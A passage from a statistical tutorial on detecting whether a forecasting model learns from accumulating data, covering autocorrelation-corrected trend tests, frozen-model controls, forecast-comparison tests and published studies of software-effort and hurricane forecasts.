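| Uncorrected | −37 | 209 | −2.49 | 0.013 |
| Hamed–Rao correction | −37 | 105 | −3.51 | below 0.001 |
| Prewhitened | −11 | 165 | −0.78 | 0.44 |
| Trend-free prewhitened | −29 | 165 | −2.18 | 0.03 |

On the company's series, the Hamed–Rao correction moves the variance in the wrong direction. With 12 values, an autocorrelation has to be beyond about ±0.57 to be significant, so the method leaves out the 0.40 at lag 1. The only significant autocorrelation is −0.65 at lag 3, and including it halves the variance. Under the rule of Collaud Coen and colleagues, the company would not accept the trend.

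### Why shuffling the errors is not enough

In a *permutation test*, the evaluator shuffles the twelve errors thousands of times, fits a line to each shuffled series, and counts how often the slope is at least as steep as the slope of the original series. This works if every order of the errors is equally likely when there is no trend.

When errors are autocorrelated, their possible orders are not equally likely. Shuffling breaks up the runs of high and low values, so the shuffled series rarely contain the long swings that produce steep slopes by chance. Romano and Tirlea (2024), in *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series*, show that the shuffled slopes then have the wrong spread even in very long series. In effect, shuffling tests whether the errors are independent, so the test can reject because of autocorrelation even when there is no trend.

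Their remedy is to shuffle a corrected statistic instead of the slope itself:

T = k^(3/2) × slope / (√12 × τ).

Here τ² is the variance of the series plus twice the sum of its autocovariances at the first few lags. The evaluator recalculates τ for every shuffled series. Autocorrelation raises both the slope's random variation and τ, so in a long series *T* has the same distribution whether or not the errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the test is exact for a series of any length.

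In the simulations, a version of this test based on Mann–Kendall gave false positives in 3.5% to 6.8% of series with ρ = 0.6, compared with about 20% for the ordinary test. It did worse with some other patterns, such as when each value depended on the one two periods earlier. In that case, the rate with 50 periods was 10.4% for a positive dependence of 0.6 and 35.4% for a negative one.

With two lags, the company's *T* is −1.74, which gives a p value of about 0.08 from the normal distribution. τ is calculated without first removing the trend, so a real trend makes τ larger and the test weaker.

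### Resampling in blocks

The *block bootstrap* keeps neighbouring values together. The evaluator cuts the series into blocks, draws blocks at random with replacement to build a new series as long as the original, and repeats the process many times. The blocks have to be long enough to preserve the autocorrelation, but Butler notes that if they are too long, each new series is almost a copy of the original.

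Butler used blocks of five on the series with an autocorrelation of 0.8. The test statistic, *S* divided by the number of pairs, was −0.27. Its bootstrap standard deviation was 0.13, roughly twice the 0.07 expected for independent values, but the observed value was still at the edge of the middle 95% of the bootstrap results. Blocks of five were probably too short for such strong autocorrelation. Butler was also puzzled that the bootstrap results centred on zero instead of −0.27. Rearranging blocks destroys any trend, so the results show how the statistic varies when there is no trend. They can be used to test for a trend, but not to calculate a confidence interval for it.

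The company's series is short enough to work out a version without replacement by hand. Cutting it into four blocks of three half-years gives 24 possible orders. Four of them, including the real one, have a slope of −0.89 or lower, so the one-sided p value is 4/24 = 0.17. Twelve periods are too few for this method, because the lowest possible p value is 1/24, or 0.04.

### Testing against simulated records

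Another option is to simulate data with the same autocorrelation but no trend, and count how often the whole analysis finds one. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, used such *surrogate data* to judge a backtest. An experience curve predicts that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. For each of 51 products and technologies, Lafond and colleagues fitted the curve to six years of data, starting from every possible year, and forecast up to 20 years ahead.

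Errors for the same technology were not independent, because each six-year window shared most of its years with the next. Lafond and colleagues therefore generated many artificial data sets of the same size and structure from their model, ran the same replay on each, and recorded the range of errors. The real errors were consistent with that range. In a separate check, forecasts from overlapping windows departed slightly from the theoretical distribution. The departure disappeared when the team took one forecast from each of 198,000 simulated short series.

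The company could test its slope in a similar way:

1. Simulate 12 half-years of errors with no trend and an autocorrelation of 0.44.
2. Fit a line and calculate its ordinary t value.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Count how often the t value is at least as far from zero as −3.31.
5. Repeat the test with higher autocorrelations, such as 0.6, since 0.44 may be too low.

A more complete test would simulate the projects themselves and run the full replay on them, keeping the training set at a constant size so that a growing record can't improve the model. This would reproduce the overlapping outcomes and shared training data without requiring a formula for the autocorrelation. But the result would depend on how realistic the simulated projects are, including the assumptions about how often shocks occur and how long they last.

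### How many periods a test needs

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a trend of a given size. The formula for the standard error shows how many periods a test needs. With *k* periods, Σ(x − x̄)² is k(k² − 1)/12, or about k³/12. If the errors vary around the line with standard deviation σ, the standard error is therefore about

√[12σ²/k³ × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)].

For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true slope *b* has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the test and 0.84 for the power). Rearranging gives

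k³ ≈ 94 × (σ/b)² × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

The company's σ is about 3.2 points. The table gives the number of half-years it would need.

| True fall per half-year | Independent errors | Autocorrelation of 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 points | 7 | 10 |
| 0.89 points | 11 | 15 |
| 0.44 points | 18 | 24 |
| 0.3 points | 23 | 31 |

The smallest numbers are somewhat too low, because a short series needs a t value of more than 1.96. The first and last rows are the early and late slopes from the learning-curve example. The company could detect the early learning in about five years, but it would need more than 15 years of predictions to detect the later learning.

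Because *k* appears cubed, a series twice as long can be used to detect a slope about 2.8 times smaller. Cutting the same six years into quarters does not have this effect, because quarterly averages are noisier and neighbouring quarters are more alike.

Coroneo and Iacone found a similar loss of power in the standard test for comparing two forecasters. As the autocorrelation grew, the test became less able to detect that one forecaster was better. Beyond a certain point, it had no power and often indicated a difference when there was none.

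With 12 half-years and a standard error of 0.43, the company would have only about an even chance of detecting a true fall of 0.89 points per half-year. A result that is not significant is therefore weak evidence about whether the model learned. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.85 points to a rise of 0.08, so it includes both zero and a fall twice as fast as the estimate. The interval is more informative than the p value because it shows which rates of improvement the data can rule out. Even a narrow interval around zero would not prove that the model learned nothing, since harder projects could have cancelled out the improvement.

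### One-sided tests, repeated looks and several measures

A one-sided test, which looks only for a fall in error, would halve the corrected p value from 0.07 to about 0.03 and make the result significant. It is justified only if the company chooses it in advance and is willing to treat a rise in error the same as no change. Most companies would want to know if their model was getting worse, which is a reason to test both directions. A one-sided test needs the correction for autocorrelation just as much, since the false-positive rates of about 20% in Romano and Tirlea's simulations came from one-sided tests.

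Repeated testing also raises the false-positive rate. Suppose the company tests the slope after each half-year from the seventh to the twelfth, and stops when the p value falls below 0.05. With six tests, the chance of at least one false finding is between 5% and 30%, depending on how closely the test results are related. The company can keep this chance below 5% by requiring a p value below 0.05/6, or 0.008, each time. It could instead run a single test on a date fixed in advance. Coroneo and Iacone mention newer sequential methods for comparing forecasters that make no assumptions about dependence, but they require a known limit on the differences in error.

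The same arithmetic applies to testing several measures of error. If the company tested five unrelated measures at the 5% level, it would have a 23% chance of at least one false finding. Absolute, squared and percentage errors usually move together, so the real chance would be lower. To test several measures, the company can use a significance level of 0.05 divided by the number of measures for each test.

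### Which test to use

The choice depends mainly on the number of periods. The boundaries below are approximate, and strong autocorrelation moves them upward.

| Periods | Main test | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | None that handles autocorrelation reliably | Plot the errors and report the slope |
| 10 to 30 | Least-squares slope with the √[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] correction | Higher values of ρ, and longer averaging periods |
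| 30 to 100 | Permutation test with the corrected statistic *T* | Simulated series, or Mann–Kendall after both kinds of prewhitening |
| More than 100 | Permutation test with *T*, or block bootstrap | Newey–West, with enough lags to cover overlapping outcomes |

With fewer than 10 periods, the Mann–Kendall test can still be used if the errors are plausibly independent. Collaud Coen and colleagues advise using the exact distribution of *S* for 10 values or fewer, because the normal approximation is too rough. Four values have 24 possible orders, and only two of those rise or fall throughout, so the two-sided p value can't be lower than 0.08. With five values, the minimum is 0.017.

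In a long series, the process that produces the errors is more likely to have changed. Casini shows that such changes make a series look more strongly autocorrelated than it is. Newey–West standard errors then become too large instead of too small, and the test can miss a real trend.

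## Separating learning from easier cases and from drift

The error may have fallen because the model learned or because the projects got easier, and a significant slope does not show which. To find out, the evaluator needs to compare predictions for the same projects, changing only the training set.

### Falls in error that are not learning

A shift from large projects to small ones can lower the average error, as an earlier example showed. The same can happen if projects become less varied. Suppose each extra person on a team adds 1.5 months to a project, and the model ignores team size and always predicts the mean duration. Its expected squared error is

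V + β²S,

where β is 1.5, *S* is the variance of team size and *V* is the variance from all other causes. With V = 6 and S = 4, the error is 6 + 2.25 × 4 = 15. If teams later become more alike and *S* falls to 1, the error falls to 8.25. The model has learned nothing, and team size affects duration exactly as it did before.

Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, uses a general version of this example to show that accuracy can change while the true relation stays constant. Conversely, if β doubled to 3 as *S* fell to 1, the error would stay at 15, and the error series would not show that the relation had changed. Rossi concludes that an evaluator who cares about accuracy should study the errors directly instead of testing for changes in the relation.

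Better records can also lower the error. If managers used to enter team sizes from memory and now copy them from the payroll, any model that uses team size will predict better. A change of method can lower the error too. A log of predictions the company issued may include a switch from simple averages to a regression. A replay avoids this problem by applying one procedure throughout.

All of these influences can also hide learning. If the company moves into larger and less familiar projects, the model's error might stay at 24% for six years, when it would have risen to 30% if the model had stopped learning. Drift has a similar effect, because each new tool makes part of the record obsolete and the model has to learn just to keep its error from rising.

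### Running a frozen model on the same cases

The main control is to run a frozen model on the same cases. Easier cases and better-recorded inputs should help it too, but it can't benefit from new training data. The evaluator subtracts the growing-window model's error from the frozen model's error in each period and tests whether the difference rises.

Weather forecasters have used this control for many years. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) keeps improving its forecasting system, but the atmosphere is also easier to predict in some years than in others. A 2013 ECMWF report describes unusually high scores in the winters of 2009/10 and 2010/11. It was difficult to tell from the scores alone whether progress had since paused or whether those winters were exceptions to a steady rise. Forecasts of the same weather by a fixed system help distinguish these explanations,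 because model development can't change their accuracy.

ECMWF's *Forecast performance in 2020* reports that errors in the position of tropical cyclones rose that year, while errors in their intensity fell to the lowest level so far. Forecasts based on the fixed system, ERA5, showed a very similar rise in position errors and also a fall in intensity errors, so ECMWF attributed both changes to the atmosphere. Without this comparison, the fall in intensity errors would have looked like an improvement in the forecasting system.

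The company's frozen model trains on the 10 cases that were admissible at the start of the series. The growing-window model starts with the same 10 cases and has 120 by the last half-year.

| Half-year | Frozen model's error | Growing model's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 31 | 1 |
| 2 | 33 | 30 | 3 |
| 3 | 28 | 27 | 1 |
| 4 | 26 | 22 | 4 |
| 5 | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| 6 | 27 | 24 | 3 |
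| 7 | 32 | 27 | 5 |
| 8 | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| 9 | 27 | 23 | 4 |
| 10 | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| 11 | 21 | 17 | 4 |
| 12 | 27 | 21 | 6 |

The difference rises by 0.36 points per half-year, with a standard error of 0.09 (t = 3.95, p = 0.003). The frozen model's error falls by 0.52 points per half-year. Updating therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the 0.89-point fall in the growing model's error. The other three-fifths would have happened without updating, most likely because the projects became easier.

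This is stronger evidence than the slope of the growing model's error, which had a p value of about 0.07 after correcting for autocorrelation. Both models do badly in the seventh and eighth half-years and well in the fifth and eleventh, so subtracting one error from the other removes most of these swings and reduces the scatter around the fitted line from 3.2 points to 1.1. By the earlier power formula, the company would need about 10 half-years to detect a slope of 0.36 in the difference, but about 27 to detect it in the growing model's error alone.

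The positive autocorrelation also disappears. The residuals of the difference have a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.71, so the usual correction would shrink the standard error further. With only 12 periods, it is safer to leave the standard error uncorrected.

The evidence that projects became easier is weaker. The frozen model's slope is −0.52 with a standard error of 0.29, so the p value is 0.10 before any correction. The fall may be part of a slow fluctuation, but subtraction removes it either way.

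The difference between two models' errors in percentage points can mislead if easier projects reduce every model's error by the same proportion. If errors of 30% and 24% halved to 15% and 12%, the gap would shrink from 6 points to 3, although the growing model's error would still be a fifth lower than the frozen model's. The evaluator can check for this by dividing the errors instead of subtracting them. On the fitted line, the growing model's error falls from 96% of the frozen model's to 78% (t = −5.0), so the result holds with either measure.

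### More data or newer data

A frozen model also becomes outdated. By the last half-year, the company is comparing a model trained on 120 cases, some of them recent, with one trained on 10 cases from more than five years earlier. The gap could widen because the growing model has more data or because its data are newer.

A moving window of the 10 most recent admissible cases helps separate the two, because it always has as many cases as the frozen model. Suppose the model using this window has errors of 31, 31, 28, 24, 21, 26, 30, 28, 26, 23, 19 and 25. The difference in error between the frozen and growing models then splits exactly into two parts.

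| Comparison | What differs | Rise per half-year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen minus growing | Number and age of cases | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Frozen minus moving | Age of cases | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Moving minus growing | Older cases kept as well | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Most of the gain comes from keeping more cases. The gain from newer cases is small and not clearly different from zero (p = 0.14). If the company's work had changed a lot, the value in the second row would be larger. The value in the third might even be negative, which would mean that keeping the old cases made the model worse.

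The third comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the number of cases, because the extra cases in the growing window are all older than those in the moving window. If old cases are less useful, the comparison underestimates what the same number of recent cases would add. The result also depends on the size of the moving window, because a window of 10 makes a weak model and a window of 60 would leave less for the extra cases to add. Published comparisons of growing and moving windows have given mixed results, partly for these reasons.

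A control can eventually become too outdated to be informative, and the evaluator may need to replace it. ECMWF used an older fixed system, ERA-Interim, as a control for more than a decade. Haiden, Janousek and Hersbach explain in *ERA5 aids in forecast performance monitoring* that by the time its successor, ERA5, was ready, the main forecasts had a resolution of 9 km, against 80 km for ERA-Interim. The old system also could not respond to some changes in the observations. ECMWF still used ERA5 as a reference in its 2024 evaluation.

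Even with an up-to-date control, a gap can widen without any new learning. In the team-size example, a second model that uses team size correctly has a squared error of 6 whatever *S* is. If teams become more varied and *S* rises from 1 to 4, its advantage over the first model grows from 2.25 to 9, although neither model has changed. Rossi gives this as a separate example, in which two models' relative accuracy changes while the true relation stays the same.

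The evaluator can guard against this by saving the model from each half-year and running all 12 on the projects from the final half-year. None of the models has trained on those projects, and all face the same mix of teams. If the later models do better, a change in the test cases can't be the cause, though the earlier models are still at a disadvantage because they are older.

### Random subsamples at one prediction date

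To vary the number of training cases without changing their typical age, the evaluator can draw random subsamples at a single prediction date:

1. Take all the cases admissible on that date.
2. Draw a random subsample of 10, fit the model and predict the test cases.
3. Repeat this many times, and average the errors.
4. Do the same with subsamples of 20, 40 and 80, and then with the full set.

Suppose the average error on the last half-year's projects is 26% with 10 training cases, 24% with 20, 22.5% with 40, 21.5% with 80 and 21% with all 120. The cases in every subsample come from the same six years and the test projects are identical, so neither the age of the cases nor the difficulty of the projects can explain the fall. Going from 10 cases to 20 reduces the error by two points, while going from 80 to 120 reduces it by only half a point. The company can therefore expect little improvement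 from its next 40 cases if its projects stay as they are.

Step 3 has to average the errors, not the predictions. Averaging many models' predictions often gives a more accurate result than a typical single prediction, so it would make small training sets look better than they are. The repeated draws are also less informative than they seem because they overlap. Two random subsamples of 80 from 120 cases share about 53 cases, so their results will be similar even if another record of the same size would have given a different answer.

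Like Shepperd and Schofield's test in random order, this design shows that more cases help the model, but it doesn't show that they caused the fall in error over six years. To account for time, the evaluator can draw subsamples of 10 cases at every prediction date and compare the average error of models built from them with the growing model's error. On each date, the subsamples and the full record then have cases of the same typical age and differ only in number.

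### Regression on the difficulty of each case

Another option is to measure how difficult each project is and adjust for it. The evaluator fits a regression to the individual errors:

error = b₀ + b₁ ln *n* + b₂ × difficulty + noise.

A negative *b₁* means that the error falls as the training set grows, among projects of equal difficulty. Difficulty could be measured by the planned team size, whether the client is new, or several such measures together. All of them must be known on the prediction date. A project's final duration would be a bad choice, because it is part of the error that the regression models.

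The regression can adjust only for what the company has measured, and it estimates *b₁* less precisely when difficulty and *n* change together. If their correlation is *r*, the standard error of *b₁* grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²), or about 2.3 when *r* is 0.9. Since *n* never falls in a growing window, anything else that changes steadily over the six years is hard to separate from it. The separation is easier if the record grows in bursts, because a steady change in the projects would not follow the bursts.

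The frozen model's error can serve as a measure of difficulty. Subtracting it assumes that when the frozen model's error rises by one point, the growing model's error also rises by one point. A regression estimates the size of that second rise from the data. Regressing the company's half-yearly errors on time and the frozen model's error gives a rise of 0.88 points instead of 1, and a fall over time of 0.43 points per half-year instead of 0.36. The larger fall is not necessarily more accurate, because the frozen model's error is a noisy measure of difficulty. This noise usually pulls the coefficient on the frozen model's error toward zero, which leaves some of the effect of easier projects in the time trend.

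### Testing the average difference

The standard test for comparing two forecasters is the Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995. It tests whether their average difference in loss is zero. If d̄ is the average difference over *k* periods, the statistic is

DM = √k × d̄ / σ̂, where σ̂² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γ_{q−1}).

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γⱼ is their autocovariance at lag *j*, and the models forecast *q* periods ahead. A statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level in a long series. The company's average difference is 3.5 points. Projects last up to three half-years, so the sum includes two lags, and σ̂² is 2.58 + 2 × (0.27 + 1.13) = 5.4. The statistic is 5.2, so the growing model was clearly better on average.

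In short series, the formula for σ̂² can give a negative value, even though a variance cannot be negative. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this often happens when models forecast several periods ahead. The company's series is short enough for this to happen, and the formula gives −0.2 if the evaluator first removes the upward trend from the differences. Weighted versions, such as Newey–West, prevent negative values.

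The test assumes that the average difference stays constant over time and that the correlation between differences fades quickly. Learning violates the first assumption, because the gap should grow. An outdated benchmark can violate the second. Coroneo and Iacone compared a simple forecast of euro-area inflation, based on its latest value, with a constant forecast of 2%. The constant forecast was less accurate at short horizons, but not significantly so. It erred in the same direction for long periods, which made the differences strongly correlated. A frozen model can err in the same way, so a significant improvement may be harder to show over a very poor control than over a fairly good one.

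A frozen model also depends permanently on the few cases it started with. McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, gives a counterexample in which two forecasters are equally accurate in expectation, but the test statistic grows without limit. This can happen when one model trains only on a fixed early sample. Suppose durations have a standard deviation of 5 months and never drift, and two models predict the mean of 10 cases, one frozen and one with a moving window. A mean of 10 cases is typically off by about 1.6 months, which adds 2.5 to the squared error on average. The moving window's error changes as new cases come in, so the added squared error averages 2.5 over time. But if the frozen model's first 10 projects were unusually slow and its prediction is 3.2 months too high, it stays 3.2 months too high, which adds about 10 to its expected squared error in every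 period. More test cases then make the difference between the models more statistically significant, even though it comes only from those first 10 projects.

A constant penalty raises the average difference but not its slope, which is one reason to test the slope. The evaluator can also fit several frozen models, each starting on a different date, and check whether they give similar results.

The growing window also makes the test only an approximation for the company's main comparison. Some versions of the test compare how accurate two models would be if the evaluator knew their true coefficients, but the frozen and growing models use the same method, so they would then be identical. A later theory by Giacomini and White deals with the accuracy of models as they were actually fitted. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) explains that this theory requires a limit on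 the size of the training set, so it covers frozen models and moving windows but not a window that grows indefinitely. McCracken also found that the test often misses real differences. In simulations with 25 to 175 test periods, it generally detected them well under 25% of the time.

*Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used the test to compare a frozen model with updated versions of itself at predicting whether two US stock-index funds would rise or fall the next day. One version refreshed the averages and spreads that the network uses to rescale its internal signals, and did significantly better than the frozen model on both funds (p = 0.005 and 0.022). Another version, which also adjusted some of its parameters, did significantly worse than the frozen model on both. Neither version learned from new outcomes, so the first version's gain came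 from newer inputs and not from a larger record of outcomes.

### Testing a difference that changes over time

An average can hide a change in which model is better. Rossi compares two monthly forecasts of the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar. One uses the gap between British and American interest rates, and the other always predicts no change. Their mean squared errors were 0.0249 and 0.0245, and the average difference was not statistically significant. But the interest-rate model was better in the mid-1980s and then lost its advantage.

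To find such periods, Rossi used the *fluctuation test*, which Giacomini and Rossi (2007), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, introduced. The evaluator slides a window of *m* periods along the series of differences and calculates, for each position,

F = (sum of the *m* differences) / (σ̂√m).

If the largest absolute value exceeds a critical value, the test rejects the hypothesis that the models were equally accurate throughout. The critical value is higher than 1.96 because the evaluator looks at many windows. At the 5% level, it is 3.01 when the window covers 30% of the test periods and 2.78 when it covers half.

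With windows of six half-years, the company's *F* is 2.5 in the first window, 3.2 in the second and 4.9 in the last. It exceeds the critical value of 2.78 from the second window on, so the test rejects equal accuracy. This does not show that the gap widened, because the null hypothesis is that the gap was zero in every period, and a constant gap of 3.5 points would also lead to a rejection.

The fluctuation test assumes that the training window is frozen or moving, that the test period is long, and that the overall variance of the differences settles down as more periods are added. The evaluator also has to choose *m*, preferably before seeing the results. For a single abrupt change, Giacomini and Rossi's *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments* offers a second test, against a "one-time reversal".

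Martins and Perron (2016), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, argue that both tests are unreliable. In their published simulations and applications, Giacomini and Rossi had assumed that the differences were uncorrelated. With strong correlation and a correction limited to two lags, the false positive rate rose to nearly 70%. But a fuller correction has the weakness Casini described, because it treats a change in the gap as autocorrelation, which makes σ̂ too large. In one set of simulations, the fluctuation test detected at most about 37% of the changes, however large they were. The company's σ̂² of 5.4 is inflated in the same way, since the variance around the rising line is only about 1.

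The dispute affects the exchange-rate example too. When Martins and Perron repeated the original analysis of the pound with a full correction, they found strong evidence that the relative accuracy of the two models had changed, but no evidence that the interest-rate model was significantly better in any part of the period.

Martins and Perron's own approach tests whether the average difference changed, whatever its level. The simplest version, called *sup-Wald*, splits the series at each possible date except those near the ends. For each split, it divides the reduction in the sum of squares by the remaining variance, and the largest result is the test statistic. For the company, the largest result comes from splitting the series in the middle, with an average gap of 2.3 points before the split and 4.7 after. The sum of squares falls from 31 to 14.7, the remaining variance is 14.7/12 = 1.22,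 and the statistic is 16.3/1.22 = 13.4. This exceeds the 5% critical value of 8.85, although that value is only approximate for 12 periods. If the test finds no change, Martins and Perron recommend testing the average difference next.

This test comes closer to detecting learning because a constant gap does not trigger it. But the gap would also widen if the frozen model were going out of date. The gap between the moving and growing windows does not depend on the frozen model. Its statistic is 13.0, and it is also larger in the later years. More varied projects could still have widened this gap, which the evaluator can check by running the saved models on one fixed set of projects.

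## What studies of accuracy over time have found

Researchers have tracked prediction accuracy over time for software projects, car sales, share prices and hurricanes. Hurricane forecasts show the clearest improvement. Results from an unchanged model run on the same storms suggest that easier storms explain only a quarter to a third of the fall in error. The rest probably came more from better tools than from a longer record. Most of the researchers who studied software projects compared training sets instead of looking for a trend, so their results show whether old cases are worth keeping, but not whether a model improved.

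### Whether old software projects are worth keeping

In *Data accumulation and software effort prediction*, MacDonell and Shepperd used sixteen projects from one organisation. They trained one model on a set that grew with each project and another on a moving window of the five most recent, and compared the results with leave-one-out cross-validation. *Analyzing the Stationarity Process in Software Effort Estimation Datasets* (Bosu, MacDonell and Whigham, 2020) reports that the time-ordered models improved on the project managers' own estimates, especially with the moving window. Amasaki and Lokan also report that the window was more accurate. A five-project window leaves at most eleven of the sixteen projects to predict, so one or two unusual projects could decide which method looks best.

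Lokan and Mendes tested moving windows on 228 projects that one organisation carried out between 1994 and 2003. They followed the maturity rule and fitted a new regression for each project. One version of the regression used all the finished projects, and the other used only the *N* most recently finished, with *N* from 20 to 120. They scored both versions on the same projects, leaving out early ones for which too few projects had finished to fill the window.

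Windows of up to 23 projects made the predictions worse. Windows of 85 or more lowered the mean percentage error by about 15%, but did not significantly lower the mean absolute error. Percentage errors favour low predictions, and the projects in this record became smaller over time, so a model trained on recent projects may have had a lower percentage error partly because it predicted lower values. When Lokan and Mendes defined the window by time instead, a window of three to four years improved both measures, lowering the absolute error by about 4%.

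Amasaki (2020), in *Augmenting Window Contents with Transfer Learning for Effort Estimation*, compared three prediction methods on the same organisation's projects. One predicted the mean effort of the training set, another predicted the median, and the third used lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients, often to zero. The table shows where a moving window had a significantly lower or higher absolute error than the growing window.

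| Method | Window of 20 to 120 projects | Window of 12 to 84 months |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Better at almost every size | Better from 20 to just under 30 months, worse above 53 |
| Median | No significant difference | Better above 60 months, worse from 55 to 60 |
| Lasso | Better from 85 to 95 and above 110 | No significant difference |

The mean had the most to gain from dropping old projects, probably because the organisation had moved from large new developments to smaller enhancements. If so, a mean that includes the early projects is too high. Lasso can use a project's size and type to adjust for this change, and it was the most accurate of the three methods even when trained on every past project. The benefit of a moving window therefore depends on how much of the drift the model's inputs already capture.

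Amasaki also tried adding back the most similar old project for each recent one. When window size was measured in projects, this made the advantage over the growing window significant at some smaller sizes, for both the mean and lasso. Old projects may therefore reduce accuracy mainly when they differ from current work, regardless of age.

These results are less certain than the number of window sizes suggests. Windows of 85 and 86 projects differ by a single project, so significant results at every size from 85 to 95 are closer to one finding than to eleven. Amasaki corrected for the number of tests, but the Wilcoxon signed-rank test assumes that the pairs of errors are independent, so autocorrelation could make the p values too small.

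Lokan and Mendes later repeated their test on three Finnish companies with 200, 103 and 95 projects, and found that no window size significantly improved accuracy. For the smallest company, an insurer, windows raised the absolute error by up to 45%, significantly so at several sizes. They suggest several reasons. Each company worked almost entirely in one industry, so its old projects may have stayed relevant. The records also covered 16 to 25 years and began slowly, with only ten of the insurer's projects in the first 18 years. A window of 40 projects could therefore span several changes in the company's work and still hold too few cases for a good model.

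Other researchers have reached different conclusions from the Finnish data. Mensah, Keung and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Significance of the Bellwether Effect to Improve Software Effort Prediction*, note that Amasaki and Lokan found moving windows reliable on it. Based on three other collections, Mensah and colleagues recommend training on 50 to 80 carefully chosen projects no more than two years old. An organisation would have to finish at least 25 to 40 projects a year to follow this advice. The invented company starts far fewer, so it would have to use older projects or train on too few.

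Giving old projects less weight, instead of dropping them, did not help either when Bosu and colleagues tried it on five collections. Where the underlying process seemed stable, weighting made almost no difference. Where the process seemed to have changed, the weighted models were less accurate than models that treated all past projects equally, although this is where recent projects should have the greatest advantage. One possible reason is that weighting reduces the effective amount of data, which is

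(Σw)² / Σw²,

where *w* is the weight of each project. If the weights of 20 projects fall in equal steps from 1 to 0.05, the model has only as much information as it would get from about 15 equally weighted projects. The loss can outweigh the benefit of newer data when the record is short and the projects vary a lot.

All these comparisons average over the whole test period, so they don't show whether the gap between the two windows widened as the record grew.

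### Training order with the number of cases held fixed

Finlay and colleagues' accuracy in predicting software builds rose from phase to phase. They also tested whether the order of training affected accuracy. They kept the first 20 builds in place and divided the rest into ten groups. One run used the groups in date order, and each of the other nine moved a different group to the front. They compared accuracy over the last 21 builds, when every model had trained on 177 builds.

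Date order gave the highest accuracy, 72.0%, compared with 64.2% to 71.1% for the other orders. Finlay and colleagues concluded that training in date order is valuable, and reported a p value of 0.002 for the difference between 72.0% and 71.1%. But these accuracies again look like running averages, because the one for date order has a standard deviation of zero. If so, the 0.9-point gap amounts to about two builds in the whole run, which could easily be chance.

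The results across the orders also give little support to the idea that recent training data matter most. If they did, moving the second-newest group to the front should do the most harm, because the model would then train on those builds long before predicting the newest ones. That order gave 68.1%, while moving a group from the middle gave 64.2%. The method also discards old data whenever it detects a change. It detected 50 changes in 198 builds, so it was probably reacting mostly to noise. A new order could therefore alter which builds it kept.

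This experiment holds the number of cases fixed, so it cannot show whether accuracy rises with more cases. It also shares a weakness with the main experiment, because in both the model trains on each build before predicting it.

### Forecasts by people and companies

People and companies also accumulate experience, and their old forecasts have an advantage over a replay because they were made before anyone knew the outcome. *Do forecasts improve over time?* (Rieg, 2010) examined a German car manufacturer's original monthly sales plans for three models in six countries over 15 years. A Mann–Kendall test found no general improvement over the years or from one generation of a car to the next, although statistical methods and software had improved. Correcting for positive autocorrelation would not have changed this result.

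With only 15 yearly values, however, a test would reliably detect only a large improvement. The power formula given earlier implies that the error would have to fall over the whole period by about 2.3 times its usual yearly scatter. Rieg, who also interviewed managers, attributes the result to an uncertain and volatile market rather than to anything the company controlled. If this is right, learning may have kept the error from rising. Rieg divided the yearly errors by average sales, which allows for a growing market but not for a less predictable one. A simple forecasting rule applied to the same sales would have served as a control.

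Bracher, Koster and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to forecast*, describe a university course in which 17 students made forecasts every Wednesday for 14 weeks, predicting the German stock index and the temperature and wind speed in Berlin. They gave each forecast as a set of quantiles, which describe the range of likely values. The organisers had published a simple benchmark for each target before the course began. For the stock index, it was the distribution of returns over the previous 1,000 days, and for the weather, it was the uncorrected output of the German weather service's model.

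Each week, Bracher and colleagues calculated the share of students who beat the benchmark. If the students were learning from the outcomes, this share should have risen, but it did not rise for any of the three targets. They concluded that learning during the course was probably limited, and that other effects, such as students switching to more complex methods, may have outweighed it. They devised this analysis during the course and judged the result from a plot, without a formal test.

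The design could have missed a moderate improvement. All the students predicted the same few outcomes each week, so their 17 forecasts contain much less information than 17 independent ones. The share of winners also doesn't show how much they won by. Most importantly, the organisers gave the students almost three years of past weather forecasts and outcomes at the start, so 13 more weeks increased the record by only about a tenth. If the removable error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, that would reduce it by about 5%.

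### Hurricane tracks since 1970

The US National Hurricane Center has forecast the paths of Atlantic storms for decades, and its errors have clearly fallen. *Improvements in Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting in the Atlantic Basin, 1970–98* (McAdie and Lawrence, 2000) measured each error as the distance between the forecast position and the position the Center determined after the storm. It compared the official forecasts with those of CLIPER, a simple, fixed model that predicts a storm's path from its current motion and the paths of earlier storms. CLIPER was built on data from 240 storms between 1930 and 1970, almost all of them before the test period.

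Comparing the official forecasts with CLIPER can reverse the ranking of two years. The official 48-hour forecasts missed by an average of 160 nautical miles in 1979 and 210 in 1994. But the storms of 1979 were easy to predict, and CLIPER missed by only 150 that year, compared with 286 in 1994. Relative to CLIPER, the official forecasts were 7% worse in 1979 and 27% better in 1994.

McAdie and Lawrence adjusted for differences in difficulty between years by regressing each year's official error on CLIPER's error, giving more weight to years with more forecasts. They subtracted the error expected for a year of that difficulty from the actual error and fitted a straight line to the results. They also fitted a curve, which gives the rate of improvement at the end of the period.

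| Forecast length | Fall per year, unadjusted | Fall per year, adjusted for difficulty | Adjusted fall per year, 1994–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
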